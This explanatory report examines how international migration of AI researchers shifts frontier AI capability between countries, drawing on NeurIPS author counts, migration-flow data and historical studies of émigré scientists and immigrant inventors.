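# How the migration of AI researchers shifts frontier AI capability between countries

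## What researchers carry with them, and what it means for capability to move

AI researchers design, train and study artificial intelligence systems. Some go abroad as students and stay, others change countries mid-career for a job, and some eventually go home. Few people can build the most advanced systems, and many of them now work outside the country where they took their first degree. Governments therefore treat their migration as a question of national power as well as jobs and visas.

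*Frontier AI capability* is a country's ability to build and improve AI systems at or near the best in the world. A researcher who migrates leaves an *origin country* for a *host country*. For someone who takes a first degree in Delhi and then joins a laboratory in California, India is the origin country and the United States is the host. Whether the United States gains exactly as much capability as India loses depends on what capability consists of besides the researcher, and on what the researcher goes on doing for colleagues in both countries.

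### The inputs, and which of them travel

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes frontier progress to computing power ("compute"), better algorithms and data. According to the report, each year training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold, training datasets grow about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six. Progress also depends on money to pay for all of this and on researchers who know how to turn compute and data into a working model.

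Researchers who migrate leave behind the data centres and their employer's money. The datasets should stay too, since they belong to the employer, but researchers take with them the skill of making good ones. That skill may be worth a lot. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Part of the improvement in data came from new ways of extracting and filtering text, which researchers can learn and take with them. The experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run, so the ratio between the two gains could differ at full scale.

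The know-how that researchers carry with them is changing. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. According to Anthropic, the remaining human advantage is judgement, such as choosing problems worth working on, spotting doubtful results and knowing when to abandon an approach. If that is right, a researcher who changes countries now brings less coding labour and more tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is learned by working with people who have it.

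Some AI developers spend far more on compute than on staff, which might suggest that people are a minor input. The research group Epoch AI analyzed spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. Staff made up about 15% of MiniMax's expenses and compute 57%. At Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 62%. Epoch AI also made a rougher estimate from press reports that compute was about 70% of Anthropic's spending in 2025.

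A small share of the budget doesn't mean a small contribution, though, because the inputs work together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the point simply: a researcher with no compute has no way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and a data centre with no researchers has no experiments worth its electricity. One way to write this down, which Tadepalli takes from the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, makes the rate of software progress proportional to

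labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the number of researchers while holding compute fixed speeds progress up by about 46%. An extra researcher's contribution is proportional to compute per researcher raised to the power 0.45. A researcher who moves to a country with ten times as much compute per head therefore adds about 2.8 times as much there as at home. A country with little compute per head also loses less when a researcher leaves than a count of researchers alone would indicate.

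The exponents are assumptions in a model of a single company, and nobody has measured them for countries. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), how easily human labour, compute and data can substitute for one another determines which of them becomes the bottleneck. If they can hardly substitute at all, a brilliant researcher who moves to a country short of chips adds almost nothing.

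### Counting people

A *stock* is the number of people in a country at one time, and a *flow* is the number moving in or out over a period. If 500 AI researchers work in a country on 1 January and 40 leave during the year, the stock on 1 January is 500 and the outflow for the year is 40. Confusing the two leads to mistakes, because a country's stock can grow even when many researchers leave.

*Brain drain* is a net loss of skilled people from an origin country. *The Global Race for Talent* (Prato, 2025) documents a brain drain among inventors, more of whom move from the European Union to the United States than the other way. *Brain circulation* is repeated movement of people and ideas between countries, from which both may gain. The biochemist Katalin Karikó, for example, earned her doctorate in Hungary, moved to the United States in the 1980s and worked on mRNA there for many years. In 2013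 she joined the German company BioNTech, where that work contributed to a Covid-19 vaccine. In general, according to *Talent Circulation Across Countries* (2025), host, home and third countries can all share in what mobile people produce, and location matters less than it seems to.

Emigration alone does not show that a country is suffering a brain drain. The standard counterexample is nursing in the Philippines. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26,835 Filipino nurses left for the United States between 2000 and 2006, after Washington made more visas available. Over the same years, 113,775 Filipinos qualified as nurses, many of them hoping for a visa they never got, so the Philippines ended up with 86,940 more nurses.

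The same may not happen in frontier AI. According to Batista and colleagues, the outcome depends on how quickly universities and training institutes can turn out new graduates. Private nursing colleges in the Philippines could expand within a few years, but researchers with experience of large training runs take longer to develop because they need access to such runs to gain that experience.

### Five channels

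A move can change capability in five ways.

1. Direct relocation: the work that the researcher would have done at home now happens in the host country. If nothing else changed, one country's gain would equal the other's loss.
2. A change in the researcher's own productivity. Better equipment, more compute or stronger colleagues can make the same person produce more. Rassenfosse and colleagues, who tracked nearly one million inventors through patent records, found that migrants became about 30% more productive after moving.
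3. Spillovers to new colleagues. A *knowledge spillover* is a gain in one person's output caused by another person's knowledge and not fully paid for, as when a newcomer explains over lunch why a training run keeps failing. The opposite can also happen. *Crowding out* is a newcomer displacing a local researcher from a limited number of posts, grants or journal pages, as when a department with one vacancy gives it to a foreign applicant and the local runner-up leaves research.
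4. Flows back to old colleagues. An emigrant may go on writing papers with a former supervisor, or tell friends at home which lines of work look promising.
5. Return. A *returnee*, someone who trained or worked abroad and went back, brings home skills and contacts from the host country, which then loses the person's daily work.

Prato's model of inventors includes all five channels, whereas most studies isolate one. How much each channel matters also depends on career stage. Lissoni and Miguelez (2024), in *Migration and Innovation*, point out that many migrant inventors arrive as students or before their first invention, with little knowledge to transfer. These inventors add to the host country's supply of researchers and may prove very productive, but they have no trade secrets from home to share. A senior engineer who changes countries transfers much more through spillovers from the first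 day.

The Filipino nurses show an effect that isn't on the list because it doesn't require anyone to move. The possibility of emigrating can itself lead people to train. India offers a closer parallel to AI. Batista and colleagues report that when the United States relaxed its cap on the H-1B, its main temporary visa for skilled workers, Indian students and workers acquired computer science skills at higher rates.

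### Absolute and relative gains

Policy debate often confuses the absolute effect of researcher migration (whether each country's capability rises or falls) with its relative effect (whether the gap between the countries widens or narrows). The two effects can go in opposite directions, as a small example shows.

Suppose a host country has ten researchers who each produce 10 units of research a year, and the origin country has ten equally able researchers who each produce 4 because they have less compute. The totals are 100 and 40. One researcher moves from the origin to the host country and starts producing 10 units. The ten people already there each learn enough from the newcomer to produce another 0.2 units, so the host country's total rises to 112. The origin country's total falls to 36, plus any extra research the remaining nine produce because of what they learn from their former colleague.

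| Gain to each of the nine who remain | Host total | Origin total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the move) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.3 units | 112 | 38.7 | 73.3 |
| 0.5 units | 112 | 40.5 | 71.5 |
| 2 units | 112 | 54 | 58 |

With a gain of 0.5 units each, both countries are better off than before and the gap has grown from 60 to 71.5. The origin country breaks even once each remaining researcher gains about 0.44 units. For the gap to shrink, each has to gain about 1.78, four times as much. Anywhere between those two values, an economist can truthfully report that emigration helped the origin country and a defence official can truthfully report that it fell further behind. (The choice of yardstick matters too. As a share of the host's output, the origin country's output starts to recover at about 0.98.)

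Prato calculates that doubling the H-1B programme would raise long-run growth in both the United States and the European Union by 4%, because inventors would work where they produce more and teach others more. This estimate doesn't show how far apart the two economies would end up. Prato also estimates that a European tax cut large enough to end the brain drain would raise EU productivity growth by 3% over the first 25 years but lower it by 3% in the long run, as American innovation slowed and Europe learned less from it. Twenty-five years is a long time in frontier AI, so a government worried about who leads in 2030 would take the early gain and give little weight to the later loss.

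### Where the evidence comes from

Migrants differ from people who stay, which makes their effect hard to measure. A *selection effect* is a misleading difference that arises because the people compared were not alike, or because of how someone chose the sample. Lissoni and Miguelez cite an estimate that migrants make up 16% of inventors in the United States and produce 23% of its patents. Living in the United States may make migrants more productive, or the most productive people may move there. Following the same person before and after the move, as Rassenfosse and colleagues did, removes only part of the problem, because people often move just when their careers are taking off.

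Economists therefore look for a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that moved some of them and not others, and use it to estimate the effect of moving. One such event came in 1999, when Switzerland agreed to free movement of workers with the European Union. Restrictions fell at once for people who commuted daily across the border, so the change affected only regions near it. Lissoni and Miguelez describe a study that compared those regions with similar ones further inland. It found that more foreign inventors arrived near the border and made the local inventors who worked with them more productive. It did not detect any displacement of local inventors.

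Most such studies count patents or academic papers because both provide detailed records of researchers. A patent lists its inventors and where they live, along with its date, its technical classification and the earlier patents it cites. Public databases of these records cover nearly every country with serious research. For some two million international applications filed up to 2011, the record also includes the inventor's nationality. Papers provide much the same information, plus the author's employer. The well-known weaknesses are that companies leave many inventions unpatented, about half of all inventors appear on only one patent, and scholars have to guess origin from names where nationality is missing.

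For frontier AI the difficulty is worse, because most of the work now happens in companies that disclose little about it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a finding that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. The news site Semafor reported that by early 2024 leading AI firms were asking staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. When the evaluation organisation METR examined the pace of research inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a clear sign that valuable know-how is missing from the public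 record.

The papers that companies publish may not be representative of their unpublished work. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and those that remain may be essentially academic work. The researchers who drop out of the published record are also unrepresentative. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a model built on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Paper counts could also overstate China's capability, because Chinese AI firms consistently publish more papers than American ones, according to a news story quoted on the blog Roughly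 Daily.

Applying the patent evidence to frontier laboratories therefore requires a separate argument for each channel. The argument is fairly easy for direct relocation and individual productivity, since an AI researcher depends on the host country's compute at least as much as an inventor depends on a well-equipped workshop. It is harder for knowledge flowing back to old colleagues, because anyone abroad can read and build on a patent, while a frontier company keeps its training recipe secret. This secrecy probably makes the backflow weaker than the one patent studies detect. It also makes the people who know the recipe more valuable to any laboratory that wants to learn it, so where they go next matters more.

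## Where AI researchers train, work and move

The best-known count of top AI researchers uses the author lists of a single conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). NeurIPS is the field's most prestigious academic meeting and accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In this count, a *top-tier AI researcher* is anyone who wrote or co-wrote an accepted paper. The latest edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), found that 41% of the researchers it traced from the 2025 conference worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the United States, down from 46%.

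### Who is in the sample

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang studied 10,280 of those authors, about 40%, whose careers they could follow from first degree to current employer. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the career histories came from OpenReview, the NeurIPS submission website, where researchers enter their own details. AI coding tools processed the data and people checked the results.

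In this count, a researcher's country of origin is the country where they took their first degree. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did his best-known work at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and now teaches at MIT, so he would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, would count as American. Cases like hers are fairly rare in the countries that matter most here. Foreigners make up only 4% of undergraduates in the United States and under 0.5% in India, according to Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a European study of the wider AI workforce that infers origin in much the same way. In Britain they make up 18%, so the rule works less well there.

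A more serious worry is that Carnegie left out 60% of authors. If Chinese authors fill in their OpenReview profiles more thoroughly than American ones, China's lead could be a selection effect. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* provides a check, using a different sample from the same conference. It drew 600 papers at random, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that 37% of the authors worked in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones. Both shares are lower than Carnegie's, but the ratio between them is nearly the same (1.16, against Carnegie's 1.19), so China's lead among NeurIPS authors is probably real.

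Both analyses also find that most of the researchers took their first degree in China. Carnegie puts China's share of the 2025 authors at 57% and the United States' at 13%, and The Economist puts them at 51% and 12%. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors in The Economist's sample are Chinese. Tsinghua accounts for 4% of the sample, and MIT, the leading American university, for 1%.

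Fewer Chinese graduates now go abroad for postgraduate study, too. About three fifths of those in The Economist's sample stayed in China. American doctoral programmes still depend on foreigners. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earned nearly half of the AI-relevant PhDs from American universities.

### Net gains and losses

Carnegie reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is the number of sampled researchers who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so it includes moves made in any year, not just 2025. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua in 2003 and moved to Boston in 2008 still adds one to the American gain in 2025.

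The totals can be rebuilt from the raw counts in a Korean news report, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). In the table below, the rows for South Korea and Europe (excluding Britain) are estimates from rounded percentages.

| | First degree there | Of these, work there | Of these, work abroad | Came from abroad | Total working there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5,903 | 4,056 | 1,847 | 118 | 4,174 |
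| United States | 1,369 | 1,214 | 155 | 2,300 | 3,514 |
| Europe | about 658 | about 395 | about 263 | about 311 | 706 |
| South Korea | about 586 | about 452 | about 134 | about 35 | 487 |

Of the 4,174 top-tier researchers working in China, 97% took their first degree there. In the United States only 35% did, so about two thirds earned theirs abroad. China is the largest net exporter of these researchers, but it educates so many that it still employs more than any other country after almost a third leave.

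China has recruited few foreign AI researchers so far. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes two years of recruitment efforts, including a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants, yet only 118 people in Carnegie's sample had a first degree from outside China and a job in China.

The *retention rate* is the share of people with a first degree from a country who now work there. In 2025 it was 89% for the United States, while China's rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. People who leave and return count as retained, such as a researcher who took a first degree in Beijing, did a doctorate in California and went back to Beijing to work.

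Carnegie also reports that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. Much of this imbalance arises because there are more Chinese graduates than American ones. About 1,250 of the 5,903 researchers with Chinese first degrees (21%) work in the United States, and the ratio implies that about 42 of the 1,369 with American first degrees (3%) work in China. A Chinese-educated researcher is therefore about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated one is to work in China. The 2022 sample had roughly 460 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States, which implies only about ten American-educated researchers in China, so a handful more or fewer would have changed that year's ratio a lot.

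These stocks give a first estimate of direct relocation, the simplest of the five channels. China has 1.2 times as many top-tier researchers as the United States, but would have 2.4 times as many if the 1,250 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States worked in China instead. This comparison assumes that all of them would have published at NeurIPS from a Chinese laboratory, which some surely would not have. Even so, migration has kept the two countries much closer in numbers than their universities alone would have.

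### How the balance shifted after 2019

Carnegie took over the count from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago that closed in 2025. The 2019 edition tracked 675 authors, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie's later follow-up of 100 of them is evidence on return migration. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for the 2022 conference, and there are now two sets of results for that year.

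| Conference, and who counted | Work in US | Work in China | First degree in US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 59% | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 42% | 28% | 18% | 47% |
| 2022, as Carnegie restates it | 46% | 27% | 20% | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie | 34% | 41% | 13% | 57% |

Either the set of 2022 authors or the rules for classifying them must have changed between MacroPolo's publication and Carnegie's. Rounding can't explain the differences between their figures for 2022. Nor can simply removing people whose employer is unknown, which would have raised every country's share, whereas China's fell slightly. South Korea's share of first degrees was originally 2% in MacroPolo's data, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reported at the time, but is 4.8% in Carnegie's. One possible change is Carnegie's requirement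 of a complete career history, which could produce these differences if authors in the United States and South Korea were more likely to have one.

The choice of baseline determines whether the share of Chinese-educated researchers in the American total appears to have risen or fallen. Carnegie says the share rose by four points after 2022, from about 32% to 36% on its own figures. But KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 38% for 2022, and measured from there the share fell. Carnegie's baseline is better for changes between 2022 and 2025 because the same people produced both of its figures. The evidence doesn't clearly show a rise or fall in American reliance on Chinese graduates, which has stayed at a bit over a third.

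China's own rise is much too large for such problems to matter. China educated a growing share of the world's graduates in the field and kept a growing proportion of them. Researchers both educated and working in China rose from 26% of the whole sample (46.3% share × 56.6% retention) to 39% (57.4% × 68.7%). About half of this increase came from the larger share of graduates and half from better retention, so another country could have slowed only part of China's growth by admitting more of its graduates.

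A falling share doesn't mean that the United States lost people, either. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew in step with the number of papers, the stock of top-tier researchers in the United States grew by about 60% over those three years, and China's more than tripled. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the American absolute position improved while its relative position worsened. (Whether an author from a conference of 5,823 papers is as "top-tier" as one from a conference of 2,671 is open to doubt, although the acceptance rate has hardly moved.)

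### Yearly flows and the 89% fall

The number of AI researchers in each country changes slowly, so it may hide a recent turn in migration. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics about AI, gives the most quoted figure on migration itself. It found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone.

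The chart behind this claim plots net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The 12-month rolling average of US net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Every value the report gives for 2025 is a whole number of twelfths, which suggests that each is an average of twelve monthly counts. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people from migration in the peak year and 312 in 2025. The US stock in the same data is 220,520.

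Net flow exaggerates changes in arrivals. In an invented example, 500 researchers arrive and 260 leave each month, and some years later 250 arrive and 224 leave. Net flow falls 89%, from 240 to 26, but arrivals only halve. Something like this may have happened, because Stanford HAI reports in its policy chapter that inflows and outflows are both declining. That pattern fits a general slowdown in migration better than a flight from the United States.

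The data also miss the largest movement of researchers, which is between China and other countries. They come from Zeki, a firm that identifies AI talent outside China through research papers, datasets and new models. A researcher who arrives from Beijing may therefore appear as a new person with no earlier location, and one who goes back may disappear from the data. In Carnegie's sample, more than half of the foreign-educated researchers in the United States had first degrees from China.

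The most recent data may also be incomplete. If Zeki records a move only when a researcher publishes from a new address, many people who moved in 2025 won't appear until 2026 or later. Arrivals and departures would then both look low at the end of the series, as they do in the data. The 80% fall in a single year depends on those last months, so later editions may well revise it.

Some decline in arrivals is still likely. Interface reports that student arrivals in the United States fell in a year by 46% from India and 26% from China, amid changes to visas and cuts to science funding. Most of the students who didn't come would have been years away from a first NeurIPS paper, so Carnegie's 2025 sample is too early to show the drop.

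Interface's study used online professional profiles to follow 1.6 million technical AI workers between April 2024 and September 2025. The share with Chinese degrees fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States, from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore and from 6.2% to 4.5% in France. Interface links this to people going home. But the shares could also have fallen because more workers trained elsewhere joined, and the Indian-trained share of the American workforce rose from 15.6% to 19.0% over the same months. If nobody had left, the American workforce would have had to grow by 38% to produce the fall in the Chinese-trained share, a large increase for 17 months. Some of the change may also be noise, since the language model that sorted profiles by type of worker was right on 80% of a test set.

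### India, Europe, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

India has a large AI workforce but few top-tier researchers. It supplies over 16% of the world's AI workers, by Interface's count. Zeki finds 50,460 AI authors and inventors there, more than in any other country it covers except the United States. But only 4.0% of the 2025 NeurIPS authors earned their first degree in India, down from 6.2% in 2022, and no Indian institution has appeared in Carnegie's ranking.

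Indian-educated researchers who do reach that level usually leave India. According to MacroPolo, nearly all Indian-educated authors worked abroad in 2019, and about a fifth stayed in India in 2022. India's net outflow in 2025 was about 200 people, far smaller than it had been earlier but still the largest in the data. Stanford HAI's description of India as turning from a net exporter of AI talent into a net absorber is therefore premature.

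Europe attracts slightly more top-tier researchers than it loses, despite its reputation for brain drain. About 40% of those it educates leave, compared with 11% for the United States. Prato finds that more inventors move from the EU to the United States than the other way, which is compatible with Europe's net gain because Europe also draws people from Asia. The head counts don't show whether Europe is losing its best researchers and gaining weaker ones. ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of Carnegie's list of leading institutions.

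Interface found that by 2025 more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years, but its data cover a much broader group than NeurIPS authors. In Zeki's data, net flows for individual European countries in 2025 are very small, with Britain gaining about 60 people and Germany losing about 30.

South Korea keeps 77% of its researchers, a higher rate than China's. KAIST, its leading science university, rose from fifteenth to third in Carnegie's ranking of institutions. The country is still a net exporter of researchers because so few move there. Only about 35 of the 487 sampled researchers working in South Korea came from abroad, so immigration explains little of the country's gains since 2022.

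Singapore, with a population of about six million, has 271 researchers in the sample, more than four times as many per head as the United States. Its two main universities moved into Carnegie's top twenty, at thirteenth and sixteenth. Canada, by contrast, went from a strong inflow around 2020 to a net loss of about 85 people in 2025, according to Zeki. That is under 0.3% of its stock of 31,450, too small a loss to matter much unless the people leaving are unusually good.

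### Researchers who don't publish

China's lead over the United States in AI researchers shrinks, then reverses, as the count becomes more selective. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of an article by Damien Ma. Nearly half of the researchers in China are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1. Among roughly the top 2% of researchers, the United States was far ahead in 2022, according to MacroPolo. The United States also produced more notable AI models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, by Stanford HAI's count.

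Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia alone, whereas nine of the top ten institutions in Carnegie's 2025 ranking are universities. In 2022 the top ten included three companies, with Google first. By 2025 Google was seventh, and Microsoft and Meta had dropped out. Universities may have overtaken them by publishing more, but American frontier companies have also restricted what their staff may publish. A researcher who stops publishing disappears from the count as if they had left the country.

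The Economist describes the same bias and adds two reasons why Chinese researchers may be over-represented. Chinese universities often require papers at top conferences for promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to avoid publishing their methods.

In Carnegie's sample, China leads the United States by 660 people. The sample covers 40% of all authors, so the full gap is about 1,650. The sample leaves out researchers who no longer publish. If American laboratories employ 1,650 more such researchers of NeurIPS standard than Chinese laboratories do, the two countries are level. This is quite plausible given the size of the leading American companies, though nobody has counted these researchers.

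Outsiders learn who works on frontier AI teams from leaks and published credits. In June 2025 Meta set up a "superintelligence lab", and a leaked list described half of its researchers as from China. The list covered only one company's initial recruits, so the figure can't be generalised to other American laboratories. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited with work on its GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is well below the 36% among NeurIPS authors in the United States, but the 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff. If only half of them did technical work and that half included everyone with a Chinese degree, the share among technical staff would be 30%.

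Leading Chinese teams have much less foreign training. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, the model that surprised American competitors in January 2025, held a degree from outside China. But Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* identifies 80 people in the company's wider group of authors who have had an American affiliation at some point.

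## How arriving researchers raise the host country's output

About two thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States took their first degree abroad. How much capability the country gained from them depends on how good they already were, how much more they produced after moving, what local colleagues learned from them, and how many local researchers they displaced. No study measures all of these effects for AI. Economists have measured them for chemists, mathematicians and inventors, and their results disagree mainly about displacement.

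### Who moves

Migrants are seldom a random draw from the researchers of their origin country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, traced their publications before and after. Between 1978 and 1991 the 336 had published 17.8 papers each on average. Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind had published 8.1, and American mathematicians 6.7. The United States therefore received people who were already more than twice as prolific as its own mathematicians. (The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the study could recognise people as émigrés only if they went on publishing after 1992.)

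Researchers who flee persecution are selected differently from those who choose to move. In April 1933 a new German law removed Jews from the civil service, which included university posts, and Austrian universities dismissed theirs after the annexation of 1938. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) counted 93 dismissed chemists, of whom 26 found work in the United States and 26 in Britain. The United States doesn't seem to have got the best of them. Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent, and antisemitism kept others out of American firms. Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, the "father" of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish.

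AI migration today is probably closer to the Soviet pattern, because doctoral programmes and companies choose the people they bring in. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* (Kermani and McQuade, 2025) describes research on the careers of roughly 450 million people in 180 countries. In that research, skilled migrants, especially those who went to the United States, were more able than people who never left, judging by wages. Part of any difference in output between migrants and locals therefore existed before the migrants moved.

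### The same person in a richer setting

The rest can come after the move. Prato finds that the same inventors patent 33% more after migrating, close to the 30% that Rassenfosse and colleagues found.

Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States published about 1.3 papers a year before 1992 and 1.6 afterwards, a rise of 26%. Output rose by 62%, from about 1.0 to 1.7 papers a year, among those who went to other countries, and fell by 23% among those who stayed. Leaving a collapsing system seems to have affected the number of papers more than reaching the United States in particular. Mathematics needs little equipment, so these figures may be a poor guide to fields where equipment matters.

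For inventors, the host country's advantages are easier to pick apart. Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2023), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, are the source of the estimate that immigrants are 16% of inventors and produce 23% of patents. They identified immigrants from the first digits of Social Security numbers, which reveal the year of issue. Someone who got a number at 20 or later almost certainly came from abroad. (People who immigrated as children therefore count as natives.)

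Immigrant inventors produced 0.093 more patents a year than natives. Among people in the same county, year and field of technology, the gap shrinks to 0.063, so about a third of the immigrants' advantage comes from living in innovation hubs and working in fast-moving fields. Collaborators explain more of it, since the gap falls to 0.015 in a model that removes the effect of everyone's collaborators. The exact figure depends on the formula Bernstein and colleagues chose, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference in individual talent comes from access to good colleagues.

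An AI researcher who moves may also gain access to far more compute, which under Tadepalli's formula could raise their contribution by much more than the roughly 30% measured for inventors.

### What colleagues learn

By 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know. That year he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, and Diaconis and Reshetikhin began solving it together.

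Because people choose their collaborators, stories like this don't show how large the gain is on average. A productive inventor attracts good colleagues, who would have done well anyway. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by studying collaborations that ended for a reason unrelated to the work. They found 3,947 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and matched each with up to ten living inventors of the same age, immigrant status and patent record. Then they compared the two groups' surviving collaborators for up to nine years before and after the death.

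Inventors whose immigrant colleague died produced 17% fewer patents than they otherwise would have, and those whose native colleague died produced 9% fewer. (Kermani and McQuade report a later revision that puts the first figure at 16%.) Given the standard errors, the difference between 17% and 9% could be chance. For patents among the most cited tenth in their field, the falls were 29% and 10%. That difference is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that colleagues benefit most from immigrants' help in their own best work.

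Two results suggest that locals learn from a newcomer mainly through joint work and teaching, and that working in the same department may not be enough. Moser and colleagues cite Waldinger's research on how the same dismissals affected science in Germany. Scientists who kept their posts published as much as before, but doctoral students in mathematics whose departments lost professors did worse. Consistent with this, Borjas and Doran found that students of Soviet émigrés in America later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students.

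Bernstein and colleagues used the deaths to estimate how much American innovation to credit to immigrants. US-born inventors produced 77% of the total and immigrants produced 23%. In the model, US-born inventors would have produced only 51% without their immigrant collaborators, and immigrants would have produced only 10% without their US-born collaborators. Crediting immigrants with that 10% plus the 26 points US-born inventors would have lost gives 36%. Bernstein and colleagues have since lowered this estimate to 32%, with over half of it coming through US-born collaborators.

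Neither figure estimates what the United States would have lost by admitting no immigrants, and the 2023 version says so. The calculation assumes that nobody would have replaced the immigrants as collaborators of US-born inventors. It also leaves out anyone who never became an inventor because an immigrant got the job.

### New people in the field

The refugee chemists provide a test that includes people outside the émigrés' own circle. Moser and colleagues took 166 classes of invention in which German or Austrian academic chemists held US patents. Émigrés to America had patented in 60 of these classes, while only other German-speaking chemists had patented in the other 106. They tested whether American inventors other than the émigrés began to patent more in the 60 classes than in the 106.

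In the émigrés' patent classes, American inventors' patents rose from 149 per class a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In other classes, they rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and patent-pooling agreements between firms, Moser and colleagues estimate the gain at 75 patents per class a year, or 31%.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom, so a second estimate uses the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for the American market. The estimated gain is 71%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 118%.

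Both estimates look too large to be the work of 26 professors. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 3,000 a year, allowing for patents that fall into more than one class, or more than 100 per professor. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were the visible part of a larger movement that included at least 34 younger chemists who went to the United States. Some of the growth may also have had other causes, such as wartime demand. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because the estimates become much less precise once each class is allowed to continue its own pre-1933 trend.

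The increase came from people new to the émigrés' fields rather than from established American inventors. Each year, 35% more people entered these fields, and about three quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Established inventors who worked mostly in the émigrés' fields patented no more than other established inventors, and slightly less after an adjustment for career stage.

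The gap between the two groups of classes was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than twenty years after the dismissals.

### When newcomers take places

The leading evidence for crowding out comes from the Soviet mathematicians. Cold War isolation had led the United States and the Soviet Union to specialise in different fields. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for each American one in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the émigrés arrived, some Americans therefore faced many new competitors while others faced hardly any. Borjas and Doran measured how closely the distribution of each American's earlier papers across 63 fields matched the Soviet distribution, and compared the Americans' output before and after 1992.

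Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation between their work and Soviet mathematics was 0.09, which implies that the influx of Soviet mathematicians cut their productivity by about 3%. The often-quoted loss of about a third comes from the same estimate, but it compares an American whose work overlapped perfectly with Soviet mathematics to one whose work was unrelated to it. Few people were at the first extreme. The most exposed quarter of American mathematicians lost more than the average, publishing 21% fewer papers a year between 1992 and 1999 than their earlier careers predicted.

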